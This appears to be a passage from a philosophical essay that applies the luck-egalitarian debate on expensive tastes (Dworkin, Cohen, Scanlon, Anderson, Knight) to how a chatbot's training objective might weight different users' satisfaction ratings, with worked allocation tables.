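Dworkin's 1981 paper describes Jack and Jill, who have equal resources, good health and reasonable success at work, and who enjoy their days about equally. Jack thinks any ordinary life full of projects is valuable. Jill, influenced by Nietzsche, thinks a busy life that achieves little is a failure. If asked to rate their satisfaction with their lives, Jack would give a high score and Jill a low one. Dworkin sees no reason to move resources from Jack to Jill just to raise her score a little, because they differ in their beliefs about life, not in how their lives are going.

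The equivalent in training would be two users who are served equally well by the same answers, but one gives them two stars and the other gives them four. A maxmin objective would shift effort from the generous rater to the demanding one.

A developer might try to correct for this by measuring each person's score against the best outcome that person can imagine. Dworkin rejects a similar correction. Suppose Jack believes that with unlimited resources he could solve the riddle of the origin of the universe, while Jill has no comparable dream. Jack's life then achieves only a tiny fraction of his ideal, so the corrected measure would move resources from Jill to him, even though his fantasy is no better a reason for a transfer than her high standards were.

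Dworkin argues that people should be compared by how much they can reasonably regret. Nobody can reasonably regret lacking supernatural powers or an unfairly large share of the world's wealth, but people can reasonably regret having less than they are entitled to. Anyone measuring how badly off people are must therefore first settle what they are entitled to, and cannot use the measurement to work that out. Cohen answers in a footnote that the theory of entitlements might itself be equal opportunity for welfare, in which case the argument does not favour Dworkin's side. Both positions imply that a low score is not enough to establish a claim.

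### Convictions and cravings

Dworkin made an exception for what he called cravings or obsessions. As Cohen reports, these are tastes that a person "wishes he did not have" because they interfere with the life he wants and bring frustration or pain. Dworkin classed them with handicaps, for which justice requires compensation.

Dworkin defended this line against Cohen in 2000. *The Resources of Liberal Equality* (Clayton, 2000) explains the defence with Dworkin's distinction between causal responsibility, which is about whether people brought about their own tastes, and consequential responsibility, which is about who should bear the consequences. For Cohen, the second depends on the first. Dworkin objects that nobody is causally responsible for the ultimate origins of their tastes. Louis chose to cultivate a love of claret, but because of some deeper conviction he had not chosen. If an unchosen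 origin excuses Paul, it excuses Louis too, and egalitarians must again compensate everyone who is dissatisfied. The objection is weaker than it looks, because Cohen treats genuine choice as a matter of degree and can hold Louis partly responsible.

Dworkin's main objection is that causal responsibility is irrelevant. He thinks it would be bizarre for people to ask for compensation because they had the bad luck to decide that they should help friends in need, or that Mozart is more intriguing than hip-hop. They accept the consequences of such convictions as their own. He contrasts them with a person who finds tap water unbearable, sees no good reason for the aversion and would gladly lose it. He thinks that others should, in principle, help this person pay for bottled water.

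Clayton adds that a taste can be a matter of luck without being bad luck. A champagne drinker, for example, may be delighted to be unable to want beer.

### The continuity test

Clayton and the philosopher Andrew Williams each drew a general principle from this reply. Williams named it the continuity test, because people's political claims should be continuous with the convictions they live by. Under this test, a community should regard a condition as disadvantaging people only if their "own views about what it is to live well" imply that it does (Williams, quoted in Colburn 2014, *Disadvantage, Autonomy, and the Continuity Test*).

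Colburn specifies that the test compares the claimant with other people, so a law against hanging the Mona Lisa in one's bathroom disadvantages nobody if it binds everyone. Only the claimant's own views count, and they must be free of factual mistakes and manipulation, but they may imply a disadvantage that the claimant has never put into words. A claim must pass the test to succeed, though passing is not enough to establish it.

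Clayton illustrates the test with David and Michael, who have the same means and share the ambition to play football. Michael then acquires a taste for cricket, which costs more, and his welfare falls. But he welcomes the change and believes his life is now more successful than David's. Clayton argues that it is implausible that Michael's new taste could entitle him to more resources than David.

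A filter built on these ideas would depend on whether Cal would rather not have the preference and whether Cal considers their own situation worse overall than Ann's or Ben's, regardless of how the preference arose. Suppose Cal prefers a rare style of prose. If Cal is glad to have this preference, a maxmin objective with a complete filter gives everyone four units. If Cal wishes the preference would go away and feels worse off because of it, Cal's dissatisfaction counts in full and Cal gets eight units.

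| Person | Filter based on choice | Filter based on endorsement |
|---|---|---|
| Louis, who cultivated his taste for claret and is glad of it | Discount | Discount |
| Paul, who did not choose his love of photography and is glad of it | Count in full | Discount |
| Someone who did not choose to hate tap water and wishes they didn't | Count in full | Count in full |
| Someone who cultivated a taste despite a warning and now wishes it gone | Discount | Count in full |

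The two filters also give different results for inherited religion. If Cal grew up in a religion and now affirms it, a filter based on choice would give full weight to Cal's dissatisfaction with answers that ignore the religion. A filter based on endorsement would discount that dissatisfaction, and the case for doing so would be clearer the more wholeheartedly Cal believed. Dworkin and Rawls would both protect Cal's freedom to practise the religion, but they treat that as a matter of liberty, not as a reason to give Cal a larger share.

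### Cohen's four replies

Cohen replied to the craving exception in 1989, before anyone had formulated the continuity test. One of his replies concerns people with a craving who never consider whether they want to have it. He thinks it unfair to refuse them help that more reflective people would get. The continuity test largely avoids this problem, since a person's views can imply a disadvantage they have never thought about. But a developer using the test could not rely on asking users whether they endorse a preference, and would have to infer the answer from their other views.

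The reply about price is harder to answer. Paul may not want to stop loving photography, and may regret only that it costs so much. Cohen thinks this is typical of people who have expensive tastes and little money. They can take responsibility for the taste without taking responsibility for needing so many resources to satisfy it. According to Colburn, Cohen later insisted that he would not compensate people for their ambitions as such, but would sometimes compensate them for the damagingly high price of those ambitions.

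Clayton considers two complaints Paul might make. Paul could say that he values satisfaction and that Fred, who loves fishing, gets more of it. But Paul values satisfaction *from photography* in particular, and he would not trade that for the pleasures of fishing. Paul could instead complain that he lives among philistines whose indifference keeps photography expensive. He may be right that another society would suit him better, but he can believe this without thinking his life is less successful than Fred's. Dworkin adds that other people's preferences help determine what is fair, so Paul cannot count them as resources he lacks.

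These answers work well if Paul finds his life at least as successful as Fred's. They work less well for Paul as Cohen describes him, because he cannot afford his pastime and his life may have less meaning than Fred's as a result. He could refuse to exchange tastes with Fred and still think that his own life is going worse. Cal might likewise not want Ann's tastes and yet feel worse off than Ann. A filter based on whether people would exchange tastes would discount almost every preference that they are glad to have. A filter based on whether they think they are worse off would let many of those preferences through, and the developer would need another principle to decide which of them deserve extra effort.

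Cohen also suspects that we sympathise with people who have cravings because they cannot help having them. To test this, he imagines a music lover whose wise teacher had warned him that a particular taste would frustrate him. If learning of the warning would make us less willing to help him, choice matters. A defender of Dworkin could accept this and say that the music lover's frustration is option luck, because he took a known risk and lost. The last row of the table would then change to "discount" in both columns, and the filter would need to record the history of people's cravings, but not of their convictions.

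In the last of the four replies, the music lover had no warning and is offered a free, harmless therapy that would remove his taste. Cohen says that if he accepts, equality requires giving him the therapy, whether he parts with the taste gladly or with regret. Cohen infers that identifying with a taste matters only as a sign of whether the person has a choice about it. The continuity test can explain the case differently. Someone who accepts the therapy has presumably decided that life would be better overall without the taste, even if he is sorry to lose it.

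Gloominess is a separate difficulty, since it is not a preference that anyone could endorse or reject. A gloomy user might be less satisfied than others with answers of the same quality. When Cohen raised the subject, Dworkin called it a borderline case and suggested asking whether the person would have insured against turning out gloomy. Cohen likes the suggestion, but thinks it appeals because luck is what people insure against. If so, the suggestion supports Cohen's distinction between choice and luck.

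### Why a person's own view should decide

People can be wrong about how well off they are, so the continuity test needs a justification. Clayton's justification is partly about good faith. People who demand resources because their welfare is low, but who do not judge their own lives by welfare, are appealing to a standard they reject. He also argues that the test lets people with very different convictions state their claims in their own terms, whereas an official list of goods would include some that certain people consider worthless.

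The philosophers Hansen and Midtgaard support the continuity test by arguing that it promotes a community whose members justify their claims to one another. They borrow Dworkin's distinction between detached values, which we can understand in isolation, and integrated values, which we understand partly through their connection with other ideals. If equality is an integrated value, we can judge a measure of it partly by its effects on other ideals, including this kind of community. A critic could reply that equality is detached, so an unfair disadvantage remains unfair whatever recognising it does for the community. Hansen and Midtgaard respond to this objection, but even if they succeed, their argument applies less clearly to a chatbot, whose users rate answers separately and seldom have to justify anything to each other.

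Colburn argues that the test, as it stands, contradicts itself. He considers several reasons for deferring to people's own views of their disadvantages and concludes that the only plausible one is autonomy, meaning that people should decide for themselves what is valuable and live accordingly. Anyone who accepts that reason must count threats to autonomy as disadvantages. But some people do not value autonomy, and under the test, a threat to it cannot count as a disadvantage for them. Colburn would resolve the contradiction by openly adopting autonomy as the aim and limiting the test to fit that aim.

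This would make the filter depend on a preference's history again. On Colburn's account, people are autonomous only if they came to endorse their values through independent judgement. If Cal's family punished every question about their faith, Cal's sincere endorsement of it might not be enough to justify a discount. The developer would have to find out how Cal came to believe, the kind of inquiry the endorsement test seemed to make unnecessary.

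## The case for counting chosen convictions in full

A developer could rank interests by urgency and so avoid asking how Cal came to believe. Scanlon (1975), in *Preference and urgency*, observes that people seem to judge how urgent a claim is by objective standards, not by how strongly the claimant wants the thing. In an example that Cohen quotes, a man would go without a decent diet to build a monument to his god. His request for help with the monument may have some force, but less than a request for food, even though he ranks the two equally.

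This gives a different reason for refusing to pay for Louis's claret. On Cohen's reconstruction, Louis's choice is peripheral, because it matters only as a sign that he might never have had the interest. Someone who drifted into a love of claret would have an equally weak claim. Scanlon allows that an interest's history may matter in one case, when someone has come to see the interest as a crippling obsession and wants help getting rid of it.

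A filter built on this view would sort complaints by subject. Reading a table with a screen reader or understanding the instructions for a medicine would presumably count as a central interest, and a preference for rare prose would not. The developer would have to list the central interests. Scanlon admits that the reasons for using objective standards seem inconclusive and may be circular, so the developer would also need a separate defence of the list.

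*Equality of Resources and Equality of Welfare* (Scanlon, 1986) describes what such a defence could look like. People with different preferences share general interests in things such as food, shelter and education. In a society with sharp religious differences, they can also recognise a shared interest in having the opportunity to pursue their religious convictions. That interest supports claims to particular resources, such as protection against discrimination, opportunities for observance, and freedom to read and distribute religious writing. Once everyone has a fair share of these, how much satisfaction people get from their religion is their own affair. Someone who wants to add to the list has to name the interest at stake, because a strong preference alone is a weak argument.

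If Cal keeps religious dietary rules, this reasoning could give Cal a claim to recipes that respect them. But if Cal has such recipes and still rates the answers lower than Ann does, it gives Cal no claim to further effort. A maxmin objective would still reward raising Cal's score, so a developer who agreed with Scanlon would have to change what the objective measures, not just filter it.

Whether an interest seems central or peripheral can depend on how broadly one describes it. Many people have no religion, so by the argument about claret a religious interest looks peripheral. Scanlon suggests that "religion or something like it" has a central place in anyone's life. Cohen asks how that something must resemble religion. It can't be by mattering as much to the person, since that would bring back the subjective ranking that Scanlon wants to avoid, and Cohen can't see what other resemblance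 would fit and also appear in every normal life. A developer could similarly make a taste in prose seem peripheral by describing it as a love of ornate sentences, or central by describing it as a love of beauty.

### Burdens that people would not give up

Scanlon gives two reasons why it would be odd to compensate believers for the burdens of their religion. Lightening the burdens might make them pointless, and people who hold a belief because they think it right cannot also regard it as a misfortune. Cohen responded with his 1989 amendment, which rules out compensation for burdens a person would not choose to be without.

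He considered two other answers before settling on that one. The first was that believers choose their religion. He rejected it because he thinks most people no more choose a religion than they choose their first language, and convinced believers no more choose to keep believing than they choose to keep believing that the world is round. The second was that compensation is not so odd when it comes from outsiders. Suppose a man's belief that God has commanded him to suffer is sapping his life, and nobody can talk him out of it. People who think the belief plainly false might give him priority for scarce recreational facilities, even though he thinks they owe him nothing. But this answer doesn't work where everyone shares the belief.

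Under the amendment, the man with the monument can ask for help paying for it, just as a poor pilgrim can ask for help with the fare. But if his religion requires the monument *because* monuments are expensive, he loses that claim, since the sacrifice is part of his commitment.

Cohen expected the amendment to have almost no effect on policy. But it changed his theory, which had attributed every disadvantage to either choice or luck, because the guilty believer's suffering comes from neither. Dworkin denies that any taste people endorse is bad luck for them, whereas Cohen denies this only of burdens that the commitment itself involves.

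### Tastes that rest on a judgment

By 2004, Cohen had come to see commitment as a reason *for* compensating people whose tastes are expensive. Knight (2009), in *Egalitarian Justice and Valuational Judgment*, describes this change, which Cohen made in his essay *Expensive Taste Rides Again*. A brute taste involves no judgment about the value of its object, as with Cohen's own liking for Diet Coke, which he doesn't particularly approve of. People have a judgmental taste because they judge its object to be valuable. In 1989, Cohen would have refused to compensate people who had knowingly cultivated an expensive taste of either kind. In 2004, he kept that rule only for brute tastes.

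Cohen argues that it is unreasonable to expect people to give up something they judge valuable just because it is expensive. Someone who has learned to hear what is good in Berg's music would have to suppress a taste she identifies with, which Cohen describes as "an alienation from what is deep in them". People whose judgments happen to lead them to cheap pleasures never face that demand. Dworkin refuses to compensate the Berg lover because she identifies with her taste, and Cohen now wants to compensate her for the same reason.

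As Knight explains, the essay also made clear that people lose their claim only if they are responsible for the *expense* of a taste, not merely for having it. The woman who came to love driving while petrol was cheap would therefore keep her claim, even if her taste was not based on any judgment.

The rule for judgmental tastes seems to require other people to help pay for Louis's claret and plovers' eggs, which is an awkward result. Dworkin described Louis as cultivating his taste to make his life better in some way, so he seems to have acted on a judgment. Dworkin thinks that acting so deliberately makes Louis's claim weaker, if anything, than that of someone who tries an expensive experience on a whim and gets hooked. Cohen's essay gives readers who rejected Louis's claim before a new reason to weigh, but it adds no facts about him.

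Cohen excludes people who welcome the expense of their taste. He also hints that he would exclude snobs and people who gambled on being able to afford what they learned to like. Knight finds this puzzling, because snobs and gamblers act on value judgments too.

### Can anyone choose a brute taste?

Knight doubts that the revised rule leaves anyone for Cohen to refuse. On his reading, the judgment that excuses a person must come before the taste. If Cal took up ornate prose without thinking much of it and only later came to admire it, Cal could have left it alone without acting against any conviction. Cohen would therefore still refuse people who chose a taste without first judging it worth having. Knight invents Jerry, who likes Diet Coke, and tries to find a way Jerry could be such a person.

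If Jerry's parents brought him up on the drink, he did not choose the taste. If he set out to acquire it, he must have seen some point in doing so, and that is a value judgment, however silly. If he took a sip out of curiosity and found that he liked it, he had made no earlier judgment in favour of the taste. But he did judge the drink worth trying, and he could have left it alone only by acting against that judgment. Knight sees no moral difference between expecting Jerry to do so and expecting other people to act against a judgment in favour of the taste itself.

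Cohen could widen the rule to protect any judgment that led to a taste. It would cover a man who picks his drinks by rolling dice, because he endorses living that way. It would leave out a version of Jerry who acts purely on impulse and has never thought of doing otherwise, but Knight thinks it even less reasonable to make that Jerry bear the cost. The wider rule would also have trouble with people who refuse to drop an expensive taste even though they would lose nothing by it, since their refusal presumably rests on a judgment too. Knight therefore thinks the narrow rule is arbitrary and the wide one compensates nearly everybody, as equality of welfare does.

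One reply to the charge of arbitrariness is that Cohen was worried about alienation from something deep, and resisting idle curiosity about a soft drink is unlike giving up music one has come to love. Knight himself points out that Cohen seems not to consider how strongly people identify with their tastes. A rule that protected only deep judgments could still refuse the curious Jerry, though someone would have to measure how deep a judgment is.

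Knight proposes returning to Cohen's 1989 principle and treating a value judgment as something that may reduce a person's responsibility. The harder and more painful it would have been to act against the judgment, the less responsible the person would be for the taste. A theatre lover who would be in anguish at having to stay away would be less responsible than one who would hardly mind. Knight would also ask where the judgment came from, whether the person knew what acting on it would cost, and how other people with similar judgments and information behave. He leaves open whether judgments reduce responsibility at all, because that depends on the correct theory of responsibility. He thinks justice may demand compensation for judgmental tastes, but he is not convinced that it does.

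A training objective could do this with a partial discount. Suppose Cal once needed one unit per point, like Ann and Ben, but acquired a rare taste in prose after long reflection and now needs four. A maxmin objective might treat Cal as needing three. Ann and Ben would get 2.4 units each and Cal 7.2, which leaves Ann and Ben with a satisfaction of 2.4 each and Cal with 1.8.

### If nobody chooses their judgments

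Knight grants that people choose some of their tastes, but argues that Cohen is committed to compensating them anyway. Dworkin's objection that Louis did not choose the conviction behind his taste goes further, because it implies that nobody is responsible for their tastes "all the way down", as Clayton puts it. Equal opportunity for welfare would then excuse everyone from the cost of their tastes, which would make it the same as equality of welfare.

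The philosopher Nils Holtug replies that Dworkin has not shown that the position collapses or that it depends on a defective idea of luck. There is good reason to agree with Holtug about the collapse. Dworkin's argument depends on the premise that people can be responsible for a choice only if they are also responsible for the judgment behind it. That premise applies to other choices as well as tastes. A gambler stakes money because of an attitude to risk that he didn't choose, and a reckless driver may have been born impatient. If the premise is true, nobody is responsible for anything, and the argument raises the general problem of free will, a risk Cohen had already accepted. If it is false, Louis can be responsible for his taste without having chosen everything that led to it.

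Dworkin can use the premise against Cohen without accepting it, because he thinks people should bear the cost of their convictions whether or not they chose them.

According to Knight, Cohen answered in 2004 that the two positions would differ in principle even if nobody had ever chosen an expensive taste, because they would still disagree about what to do if somebody did. That is a fair point about the theories, but it is little help to a developer. If nobody chose such tastes, the developer's filter would never discount anyone.

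### Two users with the same low score

Suppose Ann shares the twelve units with Dina and Eli, who each need four units per point. Dina grew up in a religion, still believes in it, and objects to answers about food and medicine that ignore its rules. Eli used to like plain prose but trained himself to dislike it, and he is glad he did. He knew when he did this that the assistant mostly writes plainly. If the developer discounts someone completely, a maxmin objective treats that person as needing one unit per point, as Ann does.

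| Whom the developer discounts | Units to Ann, Dina, Eli | Satisfaction of Ann, Dina, Eli |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1.3, 5.3, 5.3 | 1.3, 1.3, 1.3 |
| Eli | 2, 8, 2 | 2, 2, 0.5 |
| Dina and Eli | 4, 4, 4 | 4, 1, 1 |

When the developer discounts only Eli, some of what Dina receives comes out of his share. He gets two units, the same as Ann, but gets much less satisfaction from them. He would be twice as satisfied if the developer discounted Dina as well.

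| View | Dina's religious objection | Eli's dislike of plain prose |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen in 1989 | Count in full | Discount |
| Cohen in 2004 | Count in full | Count in full if he judged other prose to be better, discount if he merely likes it more |
| Scanlon | Count as far as religious observance requires | Discount |
| Knight | Count in full if she is not responsible for the cost of her belief | Perhaps discount less, the harder it would have been to act against his judgment |
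| Dworkin's identification test | Discount | Discount |
| A filter based on choice, if Dworkin's collapse argument succeeds | Count in full | Count in full |

Under Cohen's revised rule, Eli's dissatisfaction counts in full if he read widely and concluded that plain prose leaves out too much of what is worth saying. Cohen would probably not count it in full if Eli wanted to seem refined. Eli could give the assistant the same ratings in both cases.

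Now suppose Dina converted to the religion at thirty, knowing what it would require of her. The 1989 rule no longer gives a clear answer. She could perhaps have stopped reading and attending services before she was convinced, although Cohen doubts that people choose beliefs of this kind. A filter that gave converts less weight than people born into the same religion would be hard to justify to either group. Cohen's later rule avoids the problem, since Dina judges that the religious life is the right one. So does Scanlon's view, since converts and lifelong believers have the same interest in being able to practise.

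But Cohen's later rule also protects Eli if he thought carefully about prose. A developer who wants to count the convert's dissatisfaction in full but still discount Eli's needs something like Scanlon's list of shared interests, and has to explain why it includes religion but not literary style.

The rival theories may lead to more similar decisions than the table suggests. Scanlon (2006), in *Justice, Responsibility, and the Demands of Equality*, argues that Cohen and Rawls might differ little in practice, because Cohen concedes that practical problems could compromise his principle. A developer who could not find out why Eli dislikes plain prose might give up on filtering and give all three people four units, much as Rawls would. Dina would then have a satisfaction of 1, the same as if the developer had decided to discount her religion.

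## The case against judging responsibility at all

Even if the developer could find out exactly why Eli dislikes plain prose, it might still be wrong to make his share of the effort depend on the reason. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson coined the term "luck egalitarianism" in *What Is the Point of Equality?* (1999), where she argued against the view.

Anderson argues that luck egalitarianism fails to express equal respect and concern for everyone, which she thinks any egalitarian theory must do. She says it abandons people who chose badly, humiliates the people it helps, and requires officials to pry into how both groups have lived. She thinks egalitarians should aim to end oppression and let people live together as equals, a view known as relational egalitarianism.

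She directs her objections at the state, but she thinks equal citizens also need access to shops, libraries, telephones and the Internet. They plausibly also need access to an AI system that many people rely on, so a private developer can't dismiss her objections as a problem only for governments.

### The driver and the guide dog

Anderson imagines an uninsured driver who makes an illegal turn and causes a crash. He is already on a respirator, and a court has found him responsible. She argues that under the theory of Eric Rakowski, the strictest luck egalitarian she discusses, justice does not entitle him to further treatment. If he survives but loses his sight, the theory also implies that a post office may justly turn away his guide dog, even though it has to admit the guide dogs of people born blind.

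The same thing can happen to careful people. Someone who has had a run of bad luck may stop paying for insurance so they can feed their family, and then have an accident. Rakowski would also refuse disaster relief to people who chose to build near the San Andreas fault, which leads Anderson to ask whether all Americans should move to Utah to qualify for it.

The guide dog example applies to training almost unchanged. Two blind users need the same description of a chart, and one of them lost his sight in a crash he caused. A filter based on choice would discount his dissatisfaction but count the other user's in full. Usually much less is at stake than in the respirator example, but the chart might show how much medicine to take.

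How much harm the filter could do depends on what the developer discounts. If the developer gives less weight to all of Eli's feedback because of his taste in prose, Eli also loses influence over how well the system explains a medicine label. Discounting only his complaints about style would avoid this.

### Having to prove a deficiency

Anderson imagines a State Equality Board that sends out compensation cheques with letters explaining the reasons. People with few marketable skills read that their talents are too meagre to earn much, and disabled people read that their lives are less worth living than other people's. She thinks any self-respecting citizen would feel insulted, because people qualify for this help by being inferior to others.

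Jonathan Wolff made a related objection in 1998, which Firth (2013) describes and disputes in *What's So Shameful about Shameful Revelations?* Wolff considers someone who can't find work when jobs are plentiful. To qualify for benefits, this person has to convince officials that they tried as hard as anyone and failed. Wolff thinks such a "shameful revelation" would damage people's self-respect even in an ideal egalitarian society, which he takes as a reason to prefer unconditional benefits. He adds that people who constantly have to justify their claims may feel mistrusted, and that claimants often face rude treatment under existing schemes.

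Firth replies that people feel ashamed of lacking something only if they think they need it to have value as a person. Citizens of an ideal egalitarian society would not think that anyone's value depends on marketable talent, so they could admit to having little of it without shame. This is a good answer to Wolff's claim about the ideal, but Firth limits it to that ideal and to natural talents. Chatbot users have grown up in societies where many people judge one another by what they can earn.

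A responsibility filter would require different revelations. To show that a preference was unchosen, Cal might have to describe a disability, or a childhood in a family that punished questions about its faith. Cal may want to keep these private without being ashamed of them. A sincere believer would also have to present their faith as something they couldn't help, though they would rather explain why they think it is true.

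### Looking into people's pasts

Anderson's example of intrusion is a man who took up smoking as a soldier and now has lung cancer. Before the state pays for his treatment, somebody has to judge whether he should have resisted smoking more firmly, given the pressure from other soldiers, the advertising, how much cigarettes calmed him in combat, and what chances he had to quit after the war. Drawing on the economist F. A. Hayek, she argues that people in such a system have to live by other people's judgments of how they should have used their opportunities.

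According to Knight, Arneson answers that intrusion lowers welfare, so a luck egalitarian who cares about welfare would drop any inquiry that lowered welfare overall. Arneson answers Wolff similarly, by treating shame as a loss of welfare. Firth objects that this concedes the conflict between fairness and respect and merely relabels it, and the same seems true of the answer about intrusion. But a developer could concede the conflict, because Arneson's answer still gives a reason not to investigate minor tastes.

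A trained system could skip the interview and infer the history of a preference from past conversations, accurately or not. This would spare Cal the embarrassment of explaining, but the inquiry could become much wider. A benefits officer asks the former soldier about smoking, while his conversations with a chatbot might also cover his marriage, debts and health.

### People who look after others

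Suppose Cal needs four units per point because Cal looks after a sick father. Most of Cal's questions are about the father's medicines, his diet and the forms he can no longer fill in, and good answers take extra work. Cal knew this and chose to look after him anyway, so a filter based on choice would treat Cal like Louis.

Anderson thinks luck egalitarians are committed to denying compensation to people who are poor because they chose to care for others. Rakowski describes caring for relatives as a way of life that people may not pursue at others' expense. The economist John Roemer, explaining the position of Arneson and Cohen, writes that society owes nobody compensation for following a self-sacrificing path, since it owes nobody compensation for their moral views. Anderson calls the result "egalitarianism for egoists alone". Everyone needs care at some stage of life, and people who provide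 it unpaid free others to earn a living. She applies Cohen's own test of whether a justification still works when one person says it to another's face. Someone who benefits from a carer's work could hardly justify the carer's poverty to them by calling it a lifestyle choice.

According to Knight, several writers reply that carers' low incomes result from a sexist division of labour and a sexist upbringing. Carers did not choose these conditions, so luck egalitarians can support compensating them. This reply helps the women Anderson has in mind, but it makes their claim depend on the sexism. In a fairer society, a son who gave up his job to look after his father would have no claim to compensation.

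Luck egalitarians can do better by separating who creates a disadvantage from who bears it. Agnes, who was hurt rescuing her neighbour from a fire, did not start it. She moved part of the harm from her neighbour to herself. If people are responsible only for the disadvantages they create, Agnes keeps her claim to help even though she chose the risk. Cal keeps a claim too, because the father's illness would have burdened somebody whatever Cal did. Louis has no such claim, because nobody had to bear the cost of his taste for claret until he acquired it.

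This also answers Dworkin's point that people who believe they should help a friend can't sensibly regard that conviction as bad luck. Cal doesn't have to, because the bad luck is the father's illness.

The distinction works less well for parents. Rakowski says two people who decide to have a child can't force everyone else to share resources with it, and in his sense the parents did create the need. Anderson's argument from shared benefit is a better defense of parents, because anyone who expects to live into old age will depend on the work of other people's children.

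### A floor below which responsibility does not count

One reply to the harshness objection is to guarantee everyone a minimum. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that sufficientarians, who think justice requires that everyone have enough, generally believe people are entitled to a minimum however they exercise their responsibility. A luck egalitarian can adopt this minimum as a second principle and let choice matter only above it.

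The version of Cal who cultivated an expensive taste in prose has a satisfaction of 1 under maxmin with a complete filter. The developer could add a guaranteed level of satisfaction.

| Guaranteed satisfaction | Units to Ann, Ben, Cal | Satisfaction of Ann, Ben, Cal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or less | 4, 4, 4 | 4, 4, 1 |
| 1.5 | 3, 3, 6 | 3, 3, 1.5 |
| 2 | 2, 2, 8 | 2, 2, 2 |

A floor of 1 or below changes nothing, and a floor of 2 cancels the filter. If Cal's taste changed so that each point took ten units, even a floor of 1 would bring back the unfiltered maxmin result, with ten of the twelve units going to Cal. A satisfaction floor therefore gives the most to whoever is hardest to please, for whatever reason, which the filter was supposed to prevent.

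Anderson has a different objection to setting the floor in terms of overall welfare. If the negligent driver injures her leg in a crash that kills her son, his death may hurt her far more than going without surgery would. On Anderson's view, society still owes her the surgery, even if her welfare would stay above the minimum without it, but owes her no compensation for her grief, even if the grief takes her below the minimum. People are entitled to a set of particular goods, such as medical care, education and access to public places, rather than to a level of overall welfare.

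For a chatbot, the guarantee might include charts that blind users can read and medical instructions that users can understand in their own language. Cal's taste in prose could then become as demanding as Cal liked without adding to what the guarantee requires. Anderson says that a wheelchair user needs good enough access to city hall to participate as an equal, even if getting in takes a minute longer or is less pleasant. The developer could similarly check the guarantee without relying on ratings, by testing whether blind users can find the right dose on a chart. This would catch poor image descriptions that a user with low expectations rates highly.

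Anderson would not judge responsibility above the floor either. Under her theory, a smoker gets treatment for lung cancer regardless of how the habit began, but no compensation for the enjoyment lost in hospital. Her theory can also give people less than luck egalitarianism would. She would give nothing extra to someone who can't help having a religion with very expensive rituals, whereas Arneson might subsidise the rituals.

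She does allow society to recover the cost of risky choices in advance, for example through a cigarette tax that pays for smokers' treatment. A developer could similarly charge for an optional writing style that takes a lot of work to provide. Nobody would have to ask why Eli wants it. But people who never chose the taste would pay the same charge, which Cohen would consider unfair.

### How much should equality give way?

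Luck egalitarians who reply that equality is one value among others need to explain what happens when these values conflict. Mack (2023) argues in *Two Demands upon Luck Egalitarians* that they have no adequate explanation and are unlikely to find one. If equality were all that mattered, it would be better for two people to have a welfare of 4 each than for one to have 3 and the other 150. Luck egalitarians avoid this conclusion by saying that the extra welfare outweighs the inequality. Mack objects that they can say this whenever equality favors an unattractive outcome, which threatens to make the theory impossible to refute.

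In Arneson's later theory, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, a gain matters more the worse off the recipient is and the more the recipient deserves it. A developer applying this theory would know to weigh both factors but not how much weight to give each.

A training objective can't be vague in this way, because the developer has to choose numbers. In Mack's example, a power mean with equal weights ranks 3 and 150 above 4 and 4 when $p$ is above about −2.4, and below it when $p$ is lower. A filter requires at least one more number, for the size of the discount, and a floor adds another. The developer can then say exactly when equality gives way, but Mack would still ask why it should give way there. His objection is to theories that use their rankings to justify legal coercion, so it may not apply to a company that merely offers a product, although the company's numbers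 would still affect Ann, Ben and Cal.

Mack also objects that luck egalitarians count one person's good luck as bad if it puts that person ahead of others, even when it does not harm them. He compares this to envy. The objection does not apply to power means, which never count one person's gain as a loss.

The legal scholar Daniel Markovits (2008), in *Luck Egalitarianism and Political Solidarity*, thinks the relational critics have attacked an extreme version of luck egalitarianism, in which people's shares track responsibility so precisely that luck explains none of the remaining differences. He agrees that this version has ugly results. But he argues that a more moderate theory, which only adjusts shares for responsibility, rests on solidarity between free and equal citizens. Under that theory, redistribution may take some of lucky people's advantages but has to respect them as persons.

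In training, the moderate version would be a partial discount. That makes the policy less harsh but does less to reduce intrusion, because the developer still has to find out how Cal acquired the taste before reducing Cal's weight even slightly.

### A discount nobody hears about

The developer could apply the discount without telling anyone, so Cal would never have to plead with an official or read an insulting letter. This would greatly weaken Wolff's objection, which concerns what people have to admit to themselves and others, but not Anderson's. She anticipates the suggestion that the Equality Board could work in secret, and answers that her complaint is about the attitude behind the principle. People with self-respect would reject a principle that treats them as inferior even if nobody told them about it.

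Secrecy also makes mistakes hard to correct. In a footnote about public debate, Anderson says that everyone should start with the benefit of the doubt, that others may exclude a person only on demonstrated grounds, and that the person must have a reasonable chance to win back a place in the conversation. Her conditions also suit a filter on complaints well, though she is not discussing how to divide resources. Every complaint would count in full by default, the developer would need evidence to discount it, and the user would be able to appeal. Users cannot appeal a discount they don't know about. Cal would notice only that the answers never improved, and the objective would discount any complaint about that too.

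Telling Cal about the discount would bring back the other problems. The notice would have to read something like "we give your complaints less weight because you taught yourself to dislike plain prose", which resembles one of Anderson's letters. To appeal, Cal would have to describe how the dislike began, much as Wolff's claimant has to describe a failed search for work.

A floor of particular goods would ease this problem, because less would depend on the outcome. It would also allow an appeal that does not involve anyone's past. Cal could say that the developer had mistaken a complaint about accessibility for one about style, and the developer could check by looking at the answer. But a user who really is complaining about style, and who never chose to care about it, could win an appeal only by explaining where the taste came from.

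## How a responsibility filter could be written into an objective

A developer who accepts these drawbacks and still wants to discount Cal's taste has to write the discount as a formula. The possible formulas give Cal very different shares of the effort, and the most obvious one can increase Cal's share instead of reducing it.

### Counting only the unchosen part

Suppose Cal is blind, which doubles the effort that each point of satisfaction takes, and has also cultivated a taste in prose that doubles it again. Cal's four units per point are then an unchosen factor of 2 times a chosen factor of 2. If person $i$ has an unchosen factor $a_i$ and a chosen factor $h_i$, then $x_i$ units of effort produce a satisfaction of

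$$s_i = \frac{x_i}{a_i h_i}.$$

One possible filter multiplies everyone's satisfaction by their chosen factor before the objective compares them:

$$\tilde{s}_i = h_i s_i = \frac{x_i}{a_i}.$$

This is the satisfaction the same effort would have produced if the person had never acquired the taste. Under maxmin, the objective now treats Cal as needing two units per point instead of four.

| How much of Cal's factor of 4 is chosen | Units to Ann, Ben, Cal | Actual satisfaction of Ann, Ben, Cal |
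|---|---|---|
| None | 2, 2, 8 | 2, 2, 2 |
| A factor of 2 | 3, 3, 6 | 3, 3, 1.5 |
| All of it | 4, 4, 4 | 4, 4, 1 |

In the middle row, Cal's actual satisfaction is 1.5, but the objective counts it as 3 and so scores all three people as equally well served. Cal gets the extra help needed because of blindness, but none to make up for the taste.

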